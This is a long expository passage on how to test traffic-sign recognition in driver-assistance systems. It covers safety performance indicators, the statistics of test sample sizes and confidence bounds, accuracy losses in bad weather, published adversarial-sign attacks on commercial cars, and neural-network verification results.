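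For signs, a developer could similarly record how far the displayed limit exceeded the legal one, and for how long. Manufacturers could then compare results without first agreeing on weights. Kaul and colleagues caution that their measures help find serious errors but cannot replace tests of the complete system.

General driving scores also can't replace measures specific to signs. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) compares nine automated driving systems in tests where their actions affect what happens next. Their ranking by a common driving score correlated at −0.20 with their ranking by how well they completed drives that required obeying signs. Systems with fewer collisions tended to do better on signs, but nine systems are too few to rely on this.

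### KPIs and safety performance indicators

A car can miss a KPI target, such as Euro NCAP's target for distance-based accuracy, without being unsafe. UL 4600 therefore uses a narrower term, the safety performance indicator (SPI).

A safety performance indicator (SPI) has a threshold that the manufacturer ties to a claim in its safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. If the measured value breaches the threshold, the claim is false. Koopman and Kane give this definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). They explain that a false negative rate of 1% on one camera is not an SPI, because whether it is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives.

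For a sign recogniser, the threshold could come from the error budget. The worked example allows one dangerously high reading per 10,000 hours, and the safety case could claim that the fleet stays within this rate. If the cars had twice as many such readings, the claim would be false, even if average accuracy was still excellent.

A single event does not necessarily breach an SPI. Koopman and Kane note that if the budget is one incident per 100 million km, the manufacturer has to look at the whole fleet's record to tell whether an incident was within that budget or part of a trend.

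A claim can also be false when no SPI is breached. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that an indicator catches only some of the ways a claim can fail. For example, an SPI for the recall of 50 km/h signs would not reveal that the recogniser had shifted from misreading them as 30 to misreading them as 80.

UL 4600 requires manufacturers to track leading indicators, which warn of harm before it happens, as well as lagging indicators such as crashes, which record it afterwards. A car usually cannot detect that it has misread a sign, so it would have to report indirect evidence, such as a mismatch between camera and map or the driver braking just after cruise control has adopted a higher limit. Drivers brake for many other reasons, so the manufacturer would first have to check how often these events follow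 a misreading.

When an indicator breaches its threshold, according to Ratiu and colleagues, the manufacturer has to find the cause and respond, for example by correcting the safety case, updating the software or restricting where and how the system operates. A carmaker could stop cruise control from adopting new speed limits until it had fixed the recogniser. If accidents happen without any leading indicator breaching its threshold, the manufacturer needs better indicators.

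UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, so makers of driver assistance systems do not have to follow it. They could still adopt its practice of stating in advance which measurement would prove their safety claim wrong.

### How far does a recall of 98% support a safety claim?

Herd and Burton, who wrote their paper at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, used their construction sign result to ask how much a measured recall should count in a safety case. They divide the evidence into belief $b$ that the network recognises the sign, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$:

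$$b = \frac{TP}{TP+FN+2} \qquad d = \frac{FN}{TP+FN+2} \qquad u = \frac{2}{TP+FN+2}$$

With 470 correct readings and 10 misses, belief is 0.975, disbelief 0.021 and uncertainty 0.004. Each value is a share of 482, which is the 480 readings plus a constant 2 that represents the lack of knowledge before the test. The constant matters less as the number of images grows. These values give a 95% interval for the true recall of 95.6% to 99.1%. Herd and Burton recommend using the lower end, so the limited number of images alone reduces the usable recall from 98% to 95.6%.

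They then consider calibration, which is how well the network's stated probabilities match how often it is right. They multiply their belief in the recall by 0.995, their belief in the calibration, and add the lost belief to the uncertainty. The lower end of the interval falls to 94%. Fraunhofer IKS's summary for general readers, *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, gives about 95% for this step.

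The last doubt is about coverage, the share of relevant combinations of conditions (such as rain at night) that the data include. Herd and Burton did not measure coverage but tried several values. The lower end was 91% with 99% coverage and 70% with 90% coverage.

The coverage step has a sound basis, because a test without rainy nights provides no evidence about rainy nights. The calibration step is harder to justify. Recall depends only on which sign the network reports, so overconfidence would not change the count of 470 correct readings. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further studies have to check how well their method reflects the real statistical uncertainty. The starting interval is also too narrow, because the 480 images, at 30 per sign, show only about 16 physical signs.

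Their calculation does not include labelling errors. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which one model's measured errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote. Traffic signs are easier to label, but with only 10 misses, a few wrong labels would matter. If 5 of the 10 images did not show a construction sign, recall would be 99%.

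A manufacturer therefore has to decide before the test which recall figure it will use. If its safety case requires a recall of at least 95%, the measured 98% meets that requirement, but the 94% that remains after Herd and Burton's first two steps does not.

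## How many test signs does it take to show that a bound is met?

A recogniser's true error rate is the share of signs it would misread among all those that cars with its software will pass. A test covers only a sample of these signs, so the error rate in the test can differ from the true rate. For example, a recogniser with a true error rate of 5% would misread two or fewer of 100 test signs in about 12% of such tests. To show that a limit is met, a tester therefore needs a confidence bound, an error rate that the true rate is unlikely to exceed, given the test results.

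### Tests without errors

Suppose that the true error rate is $p$ and that the signs are independent, so an error on one sign does not make an error on another more likely. The recogniser then reads $n$ signs in a row correctly with probability $(1-p)^n$. If this probability is 5% or less, a recogniser with an error rate of $p$ or more would rarely get through the test without an error. The number of signs needed follows from

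$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 10%, $0.9^{28}$ is 5.2% and $0.9^{29}$ is 4.7%, so the tester needs 29 signs. For small error rates, $n$ is roughly $3/p$. The limit of 1 in 10,000 from the cruise control example therefore takes about 30,000 signs, all read correctly. At 20 signs per hour, that is 1,500 hours of driving, which a carmaker could manage with a small fleet.

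As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence means that if the true error rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the recogniser has a 95% probability of meeting the bound. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption about how good the recogniser was likely to be before the test.

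### Tests with some errors

If the recogniser makes $k$ errors, the tester needs enough signs to make $k$ or fewer errors unlikely at the limit:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

| Errors in the test | Signs needed to show less than 10% | Signs needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 46 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 61 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | 103 | about 105,000 |

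The tester has to choose a row before the test. If a tester plans for 29 signs, sees an error and then continues to 46, the recogniser gets a second chance to pass, and the risk of passing one that doesn't meet the bound rises above 5%.

The first row is also a gamble for the manufacturer. A recogniser with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of reading 30,000 signs without an error. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for planning a test that is fair to both sides. With $p_0$ as the limit and $p$ as the rate that the manufacturer expects,

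$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha\, s + z_\beta\, s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2 \qquad \text{with } s^2 = p(1-p) \text{ and } s_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the risk of failing a good recogniser and $\beta$ is the risk of passing a bad one. If both are 5%, both $z$ values are 1.645, and the test needs about 315,000 signs. The recogniser could then misread about 22 of them and still pass. The 30,000 signs are therefore a minimum, and a manufacturer that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either ten times as many or a much better recogniser.

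### What the audit's images can show

In the BSI audit, the network read 78.7% of 2,580 images in simulated heavy rain correctly. If the images were independent, the 95% interval for its true accuracy in that rain is

$$0.787 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.787 \times 0.213}{2{,}580}} \approx 0.787 \pm 0.016$$

or 77.1% to 80.3%. This is far below the required 90%, so the fail is clear.

A pass would have been less convincing, because a network with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would pass such a test about half the time. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 10%, the network could have misread at most about 230 images, but the audit allowed 257.

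The images say even less about single sign types. If the 43 classes had equal shares, there were 60 images of each. Sixty correct readings show an error rate below about 4.9% for one class. But an auditor who states such a bound for all 43 classes has 43 chances to be wrong. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk by the number of classes, and the bound for each class becomes

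$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{43}\right)^{1/60} \approx 10.7\%$$

By this standard, the test had too few images to show 90% accuracy in all classes at once, even with a perfect score. A perfect score on 65 images per class would have been enough.

The correction is stricter than a single pass-or-fail verdict on the network requires. If the network passes only when all 43 classes are free of errors, a class with a true error rate of 10% would get through its 60 test signs without an error 0.2% of the time ($0.9^{60}$). The correction matters when the auditor publishes a bound for each class or picks out the classes that did well.

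Misreadings are a bigger obstacle than the correction. Even without the correction, a class with 60 images can have at most one misreading if it is to show an error rate below 10%. With two misreadings, the measured accuracy is 97%, but the result falls just short of showing that the true accuracy is above 90%.

The same problem affects estimates for particular confusions. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* derives a probability for each pair of signs from a confusion matrix on the GTSRB test set. If a network never misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h in a test, the measured rate of that confusion is zero, but if the test has only 60 images of 30 km/h signs, the true rate could still be nearly 5%.

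### Many images of few signs

All these calculations treat each image as independent, but successive frames of one sign show the same dirt, lighting and background. GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign, so the audit's 60 images of a class could come from as few as two signs.

This objection does not change the audit's conclusion. In the extreme case, the 2,580 images show 86 signs, and the network gets the 30 images of each sign either all right or all wrong. The uncertainty then grows from 1.6 to almost 9 percentage points, but the upper end of the interval is still only about 87%.

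Claims of very low error rates suffer much more. The 12,630 images in the GTSRB test set show about 420 signs. If a network read every image correctly, counting by image would show an error rate below 0.024%, while counting by sign would show only that it was below 0.7%. The truth lies between the two and depends on how strongly the results for one sign agree. With $m$ images per sign and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the images are worth

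$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 12,630 images to about 815. Counting each sign once avoids having to estimate $\rho$, though signs on the same drive can still share a dirty windscreen or a low sun.

Pai calculates that a test of the runway sign detector needs 26,393 independent images to keep the measured miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one with 99.9% confidence. Twelve frames from one approach to a sign are not independent, so they do not count as twelve images. The number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is pessimistic, as Pai notes, because it holds for any distribution of errors. At a miss rate near 10%, the normal approximation would give about 6,800 images.

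Related images can also make a network look better than it is. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against putting images from one video recording into both the training and the test data. The network might then recognise a particular sign in front of a particular hedge, which would not help it on other roads.

### Test roads, labels, rare signs and updates

Testing more signs does not help if they come from roads that don't represent those where the system will be used. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could calculate this from their existing data by weighting the results for cats and dogs by each animal's real share.

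Weighting can correct for a test set whose mix of conditions differs from the market's, but it can't make up for having too few signs in one condition. Suppose a recogniser reads 1,000 signs correctly, 950 in dry weather and 50 in rain, for a market where 20% of signs are seen in rain. A thousand correct readings would normally show that the error rate is below 0.3%. But the 50 rain signs show only that the error rate in rain is below 5.8%. Weighted by 20%, that contributes 1.2% to the overall bound, making it four times as high as 0.3%.

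Wiesbrock suggests dividing the operating domain into groups until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically. Estimates of how often each condition occurs may also be wrong or go out of date. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant AI by situation, describes earlier Bayesian methods that treat the mix of conditions as uncertain too.

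Labelling errors also limit what a test can show. If people mislabel 1 sign in 1,000, a perfect recogniser appears to make 30 errors on 30,000 signs and fails a bound of 1 in 10,000. Checking those 30 signs by hand would show that the labels are wrong. But the check would miss signs where the label and the recogniser's reading have the same error, which can happen if another network suggested the labels.

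Rare signs are the hardest to test in sufficient numbers. If 1 sign in 1,000 is of a certain type, a car that passes 20 signs an hour encounters one every 50 hours. Finding 29 of them takes about 1,450 hours, and finding 29 in rain takes about 29,000 hours if it rains 5% of the time. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for this type alone would take about 30,000 such signs, or 1.5 million hours of driving, and the country may not have that many of them.

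An average over all signs cannot replace these tests. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that detects people on the tracks and meets its error limit on average, but misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. Wiesbrock would require separate proof that the limit is met for each group.

Finally, the evidence applies only to the software version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that data from earlier versions of a learned component are unlikely to support a claim about a new one, because nobody can explain well enough what retraining has changed. However, a sign recogniser's readings do not affect what the camera sees, so the manufacturer can run the new version on the old recordings without driving again.

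However, reusing a test set weakens the evidence it provides. A version with an error rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An auditor can prevent this by keeping some recordings secret and using them only for the final version.

### A test for residual error on railways

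In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues wanted to measure a network's residual error, meaning the errors that remain after training. Their network detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. They consider a miss rate of about 4% acceptable for one camera unit because the train would combine several independent units.

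Peleska and colleagues' simpler test treats the network as a black box. It needs 367,702 images to measure a miss rate of about 4% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99.9% confidence. They call the independence of these images the crucial problem. A person might choose a cow, a car and a fallen tree as three different obstacles, but the network may process two of them in almost the same way and never use some of its other connections.

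Their second test therefore uses an algorithm that analyses the network's layers and sorts images into equivalence classes, groups that the network processes in a similar way. Testers then draw random batches of images, each large enough to contain every known class. In a worked example with 330 classes of errors, a batch needs 52,617 images on average to cover them all, and 90,000 were always enough in simulations. With five batches of 90,000, or 450,000 images, and a measured miss rate of 2%, the upper bound is about 2.1%.

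The test also limits the probability that testers have overlooked a class. In simulations, all five batches contained a class that made up 1 in 10,000 images, but one batch missed a class that made up 1 in 100,000. Peleska and colleagues conclude that any overlooked class makes up at most 1 in 100,000 images. The formula for error-free tests supports this conclusion. If 450,000 random images contain no new class, the 95% upper bound on such a class's share of images is about 1 in 150,000.

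The second test gives better coverage than the first but needs more images, which must still represent real tracks. Peleska and colleagues had no public set of real railway obstacles and used invented figures for the number and frequency of classes, so their example shows how the calculation works but not that it predicts errors. Wiesbrock doubts whether this kind of method, which divides images according to a network's internal structure, would work for more complex recognition systems.

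### Making errors more frequent

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by choosing cases that are likely to cause errors. If the tester picks case $x$ with probability $q(x)$ instead of its real probability $r(x)$, each error has a weight of $r(x)/q(x)$. An error on a case that the test includes 100 times as often as it really occurs counts for one hundredth, so the estimate is still correct on average.

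The possible reduction in test cases is large. Ordinary random sampling takes about a million cases to estimate an error rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate, because this precision requires about 100 errors.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) applies the method to MicronNet, a small sign classifier that reads 98.7% of GTSRB images correctly. The test takes one correctly read image from each class and adds random noise to every pixel. A second network, trained on 40,000 images to predict whether MicronNet will be right, helps find the kinds of noise most likely to cause an error. The sampler then draws mainly noise that is close to those kinds.

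This works because the tester made the noise and knows how probable each pattern is. Nobody knows the probability of a particular combination of spray, glare and a bent sign, so the weights for real driving would be guesses. The experiment also measures errors around one image per class, not on the roads. The search stopped after the first 100 of the most harmful noise patterns, and if such a search misses an important group of errors, the estimate can be too low.

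### Using evidence from before the test

A manufacturer usually has some evidence before the final test, such as simulations or results from similar products. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the test results, but they normally need a complete probability distribution for the error rate, which is hard to justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the error rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test results are included.

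Write $\theta$ for the prior confidence, $\varepsilon$ for the rate it refers to and $b$ for the required limit. The worst distribution puts a probability of $\theta$ on exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ correct readings, the confidence that the limit is met is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the statement above, reaching 95% confidence takes about 17,300 correct readings instead of 30,000. The number falls to about 8,300 if the prior confidence is 90% and rises to about 32,700 if it is 50%, in which case the prior evidence does not shorten the test. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test at all. Because the required number of readings depends so much on the prior confidence, an auditor should examine the evidence for it as closely as the test itself.

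Under this method too, errors during the test make it much harder to show that the bound is met. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how any failure counts as extremely strong evidence that the software almost always fails if the prior statement is too simple. The assessor can avoid this by giving probabilities for several ranges of the error rate, but must justify each probability.

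Salako and Zhao also examine test results that may be correlated. In some cases, a test without failures then gives less confidence than a test with a few failures. A likely reason is that a long unbroken run of successes could mean that results come in streaks, in which case the whole run provides little more evidence than one success. They also find that testing is futile if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, because even good results eventually reduce it.

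### Data from customers' cars

Cars on the road pass far more signs than any test fleet, but the manufacturer needs to know what each sign really showed, and a log may leave out details that matter. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) use an invented record of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only that there were four failures, an assessor would not know how many were dangerous. They show that even attempts to use such data cautiously can lead to overly optimistic claims. A log of sign readings should therefore record which limit the car displayed and which was correct, not just that they differed. Their method also assumes that the labels are right.

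Comparing the camera's readings with the map would find many errors with little effort, but it would miss errors that both share, as on the exit lane that Bargeton and colleagues encountered. Suppose a fleet reports a million signs and the two sources disagree on 1% of them. People could check all 10,000 disagreements. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the other 990,000 readings are wrong, they would still have to check about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. Fleet data can therefore replace most of the test driving, but people would still have to label the signs.

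## How far does recognition fall in bad conditions and under attack?

A tester who has enough signs recorded in rain, fog or darkness can measure how much accuracy a recogniser loses in those conditions. Some research networks lose a few percentage points and others nearly 40%, depending on the condition, its severity and what the tester counts. Complete systems on the road can lose less, because their cameras capture each sign many times. Deliberate attacks cause the largest accuracy losses in research networks, but most of the attacks researchers have tried on commercial cars had no effect.

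### The BSI case study

BSI first studied the question in 2020, two years before its audit project. In *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues tested two networks on the 12,630 test images of GTSRB. The larger one, Inception-v3, had been pretrained on a general image collection before they trained it on signs, and it classified 99.0% of the images correctly. A smaller version trained only on signs reached 97.4%.

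The images were altered with software. The robustness score is the share of images that a network still reads correctly under every permitted version of a change, and it includes only images that the network reads correctly before the change. For a rotation of up to 15 degrees, an image fails if the network misreads it at even one angle in that range. The score is therefore stricter than accuracy on images rotated by a random angle.

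Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random image noise, rotation, and changes in brightness or hue across the whole image. They did much worse when some parts of the image became brighter and others darker, as happens when a shadow falls across a sign. Their robustness to a single sticker of varying size, position and angle was very low, and Berghoff and colleagues note that such stickers are not uncommon in cities. The smaller network also often failed in direct sunlight and at very low brightness.

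Combined changes did more damage than single ones. In one example, 94.7% of images withstood a shift in position and 93.0% a change in size, but only 85.5% withstood both at once. Even if no image failed both single tests, at least 87.7% must have passed both, so at least 2.2% failed only when the changes were combined. A car driving at dusk in the rain meets several changes together, so scores for one condition at a time may be too favourable.

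These results are for two networks that Berghoff and colleagues trained with very limited resources, and they expect carmakers' networks to be more robust. Both networks were also trained on rotated and recoloured images, which probably explains some of their best scores.

### Distant signs, rare signs and snow

A much larger test appeared in 2026. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, compared 19 networks on 233,611 images of 454 sign types from around the world. They reported separate results for images smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, in which the digits of a distant sign are hard to make out, and for rare sign types, with fewer than 40 test images each. Five of the networks show the range:

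| Network | All images | Small images | Rare types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 87.7% | 83.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.7% | 87.9% | 80.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 94.3% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| MAE | 91.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 93.1% | 92.9% |

ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.4% to 12.3% on small images. CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, had the highest accuracy in all three columns. All 19 networks did worse on rare sign types than on small images. MobileNetV3, a network designed for small computers, was as accurate as ResNet-50 on all images and on small ones, but 2.9 percentage points less accurate on rare types.

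These falls are moderate, partly because only their size makes the small images hard to read, and some may show a sign in perfect weather. The scores could also be slightly too high. Zhao and colleagues kept each image and its altered copies in the same set, training or test, but that alone does not prevent two photographs of the same physical sign from being split between the sets.

Snow can reduce accuracy far more. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes a test on CURE-TSR, a collection of sign images with graded levels of snow and other disturbances. All the networks did well at snow level 2. By level 5, ordinary networks had lost nearly 40% of accuracy, while those trained to cope with such changes had lost 20 to 25%. An allowed error rate for snow therefore needs a stated severity, preferably in a unit that other testers can reproduce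 outdoors, such as visibility in metres, rather than as a level in one dataset.

### Simulated and real weather

A tester can use simulated weather to compare the same sign with and without rain while keeping everything else the same. Photographs taken in real weather show real droplets and reflections, but the roads, traffic and speeds differ too. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes datasets of both kinds. RainCityscapes and Foggy Cityscapes contain clear photographs with rain or fog added by software. ACDC contains about 4,000 real photographs from Switzerland, divided almost equally between fog, rain, snow and night. It is meant to test how well software labels the regions of a street scene, not how well it reads signs.

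The largest set of real-weather results for signs comes from Lazar and colleagues, whose system combines a camera with a laser scanner. They measured the share of signs that it failed to detect:

| Condition | Recorded sequences | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 176,238 | 0.52% |
| Moderate rain | 5,265 | 0.34% |
| Heavy rain | 1,271 | 0.44% |
| Heavy snow | 2,046 | 0.27% |
| Fog | 1,629 | 0.72% |
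| Day | 145,412 | 0.67% |
| Night | 63,641 | 0.17% |

Fog was the only condition in which recognition was worse than in clear weather. Lazar and colleagues think that cars drive more slowly in rain and snow, which gives the system more images of each sign. At night, signs reflect the headlights and stand out against a dark background. Fog reduces contrast in the camera image and scatters the laser sensor's light.

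These figures cover only detection, and they do not show that rain improves it. Human annotators decided which signs were there, and they too can overlook a sign in bad light. Lazar and colleagues treat the night figure as a lower bound for this reason, and the same could apply to heavy rain and snow. The system also missed more signs on motorways (1.16%) than in towns (0.32%), so the rainy recordings would look better than the clear ones if a larger share of them came from towns.

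Mishra and colleagues' camera-only system did less well. In real rain, its detector's average precision, a score for how well it finds signs, fell to 61.2%. The system keeps its locked labels when rain lowers its confidence. This raised the classification step's recall slightly, to 72.7%, but lowered its precision. On a drive with signs in unusual designs, or of types that the classifier had never learned, it read only 37% correctly.

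A tester could film the same signs in dry weather and in real rain, add simulated rain to the dry recordings, and compare how much each kind of rain lowers a particular recogniser's accuracy. Without this comparison, the 79% accuracy in the 2022 audit's simulated rain can't be used to estimate accuracy in real rain.

None of these tests give separate scores for faded or dirty signs. Lazar and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how much of a sign is covered. It detected 92% of covered signs, but correctly labelled the degree of covering for only 36% of those that were three-quarters hidden. It may be accurate enough to warn the rest of the system that a reading is doubtful, but not to judge which covered signs are still readable.

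### Are the falls spread evenly?

Recognition seems to fall more for some sign types than for others. On Zhao and colleagues' small images, ResNet-50's accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower than on all images, and its recall averaged over the sign types was 8.7 points lower. For CLIP, the drops were 2.2 and 5.0 points. Rarer types count for more in the averaged recall than in accuracy, so recognition must have fallen more for them. Some types probably have only a handful of small images, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

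Networks also confuse some pairs of signs more often than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* reports that the networks it examines frequently read a 20 limit as 70 and a school crossing sign as a cycle crossing. Misreading the speed limit is dangerous, while confusing the two crossings is nearly harmless. Blurring one digit could make the speed limit error more common without much effect on other signs.

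Bad weather can worsen sign detection more than the detection of larger objects. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) reports scores between 0 and 1 for a detector trained partly on artificial bad-weather images. Its score for signs fell from 0.338 in the default weather to 0.140 in fog, 0.106 in snow, 0.100 at night and 0.076 in rain. Its score for vehicles fell only from 0.576 to 0.498 in rain. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a camera system that detects cars well in rain will also detect signs well.

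The loss similarly varies between types of road user. Detectors trained in clear daylight lost more than half their performance on buses in rain and in snow, and over three quarters at night, according to *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). For pedestrians, the loss in snow was typically below 15%. These results are only an analogy for signs, but they are a reason to ask for results by sign type within each kind of weather. None of the sign tests described here gives results by sign type for real rain or snow.

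### What does an attack test measure?

To estimate worst-input accuracy, testers search for the most harmful change to each image within a set limit. In tests by Berghoff and colleagues, the smaller network failed on more than a third of images when the search could change a few pixels freely, and on about half when it could change every pixel slightly. Under the second limit, the larger network failed on almost every image, although it was more accurate than the smaller one on unaltered images. Random noise had hardly affected either network. The noise and the searched changes differed in strength, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a network can withstand nearly all random disturbances even when almost every image has a small change that would make it fail.

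An attack score therefore measures how little an image must change before the network misreads it, not how likely a car is to encounter such a change. The 2022 audit's network read 21% of images correctly under attack, which means that someone who could alter the camera image precisely could usually make the network misread the sign.

### Attacks on commercial cars

People outside the car can put a sticker or poster on a sign, though they usually can't edit the car's camera images. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack using altered signs against a commercial car's sign classifier. The attack used speed limit signs in real driving conditions. The paper did not show how many other cars were vulnerable.

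In a broader study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks from earlier research on four car models from leading brands in the United States. The attacks were meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the car. Because carmakers do not publish their networks, Wang and colleagues designed the altered signs against public networks and then tried them on the cars.

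They first rebuilt three published attacks and confirmed that they worked on research networks, with success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public network and car model had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to a network they had not been designed for. But the attacks that did work succeeded 100% of the time against one of the functions tested.

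One likely reason for the low overall rate is that the cars remember signs. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the type and position until it has passed the sign. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If each of $n$ moments is independent and the attack works with probability $p$, then

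$$P(\text{sign hidden}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With ten moments and $p = 0.9$, the car misses the real sign 35% of the time but almost always accepts the false one. With $p = 0.5$, it misses the real sign 0.1% of the time and accepts the false one 99.9% of the time. Real moments are not independent, but hiding a real sign is still harder than getting a false one accepted. Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with this memory included. Some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% then succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

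The same memory should help in bad weather, since the system needs only one clear view between wiper strokes to store a sign. It could also make a brief false reading last longer.

The study is good evidence that laboratory success rates overstate the threat to cars on sale, at least for hiding attacks, but weaker evidence that the cars are safe. The road tests left out attacks that make a car detect a nonexistent sign, which the memory makes easier, and attacks that make it misread one speed limit as another. The 30 combinations were also not a random sample of what an attacker might try, and a determined attacker would keep only the ones that worked.

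### What can a verifier prove?

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. A verifier is software that tries to settle the matter for one image. Let $s_k(x)$ be the network's score for sign type $k$ on image $x$, and $y$ the true type. The verifier tries to show that

$$s_y(x+\delta) > s_k(x+\delta) \quad \text{for every } k \neq y \text{ and every } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

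which means that no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel can alter the answer. It can't try every altered image, as there are far too many. Instead, the leading tools calculate upper and lower bounds on the values in each layer of the network, given all the permitted images. If the lowest possible score for the true sign is above the highest possible score for the others, the proof is complete. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It ends with a proof, a harmful image or no answer within the time limit.

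Sign recognition is hard for these tools. Postovan and Eraşcu (2023), in *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, explain that a reasonably accurate sign classifier needs convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns and increase the number of parameters (the values a network learns in training). For computers with little power, they built compact networks whose weights are mostly +1 or −1. These networks became the traffic sign task in the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP. In 2023, the task's first year, four of seven tools produced results for it, according to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023).

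The task has three networks and three GTSRB images for each. The verifiers check every image with $\varepsilon$ = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. That makes 45 cases, and the verifiers have up to 480 seconds for each.

| Image size | Parameters | Accuracy on German signs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 81.54% |

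Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that no tool proved any of the 45 cases. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, found a harmful image in 36 cases, the second-best in 22 and the third in one.

The verifiers could not prove robustness in those 36 cases because the network does give a wrong answer within the limit. The other nine cases remain unresolved. The 45 cases cover only nine images, and a change that is harmful at a limit of 1 is also permitted at 3, 5, 10 and 15, so the result does not mean that 80% of signs are vulnerable.

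Network size alone doesn't explain the lack of proofs either. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for a general image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those cases let only one pixel change. Another task used a sign detector with about 100,000 parameters and only two input values that could vary. Four tools settled all 39 of its cases, with 11 proofs and 28 harmful inputs, so the share of cases in which the detector is robust is known exactly (28%). Usually a tester gets only a range for worst-input accuracy, from the share of cases proved robust to the share without a known harmful image.

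Proofs can take a long time even for networks trained to make them easier. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 checks on six such networks for recognising everyday objects, 2,994 of which took more than 1,000 seconds. Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 verifier competition, one entrant gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. The organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check. An auditor would need such proofs before relying on a verifier's answers.

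A valid robustness proof covers one image, one network and one kind of change. Berghoff and colleagues note that most verification work deals with bounded pixel changes, and that even simple rotations are hard to handle. A proof for changes of up to 5 brightness levels per pixel would not cover heavy rain, a sticker or a tilted sign. They warn that such proofs can give a false sense of security unless developers also test many other changes.

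### Guarantees from smoothing

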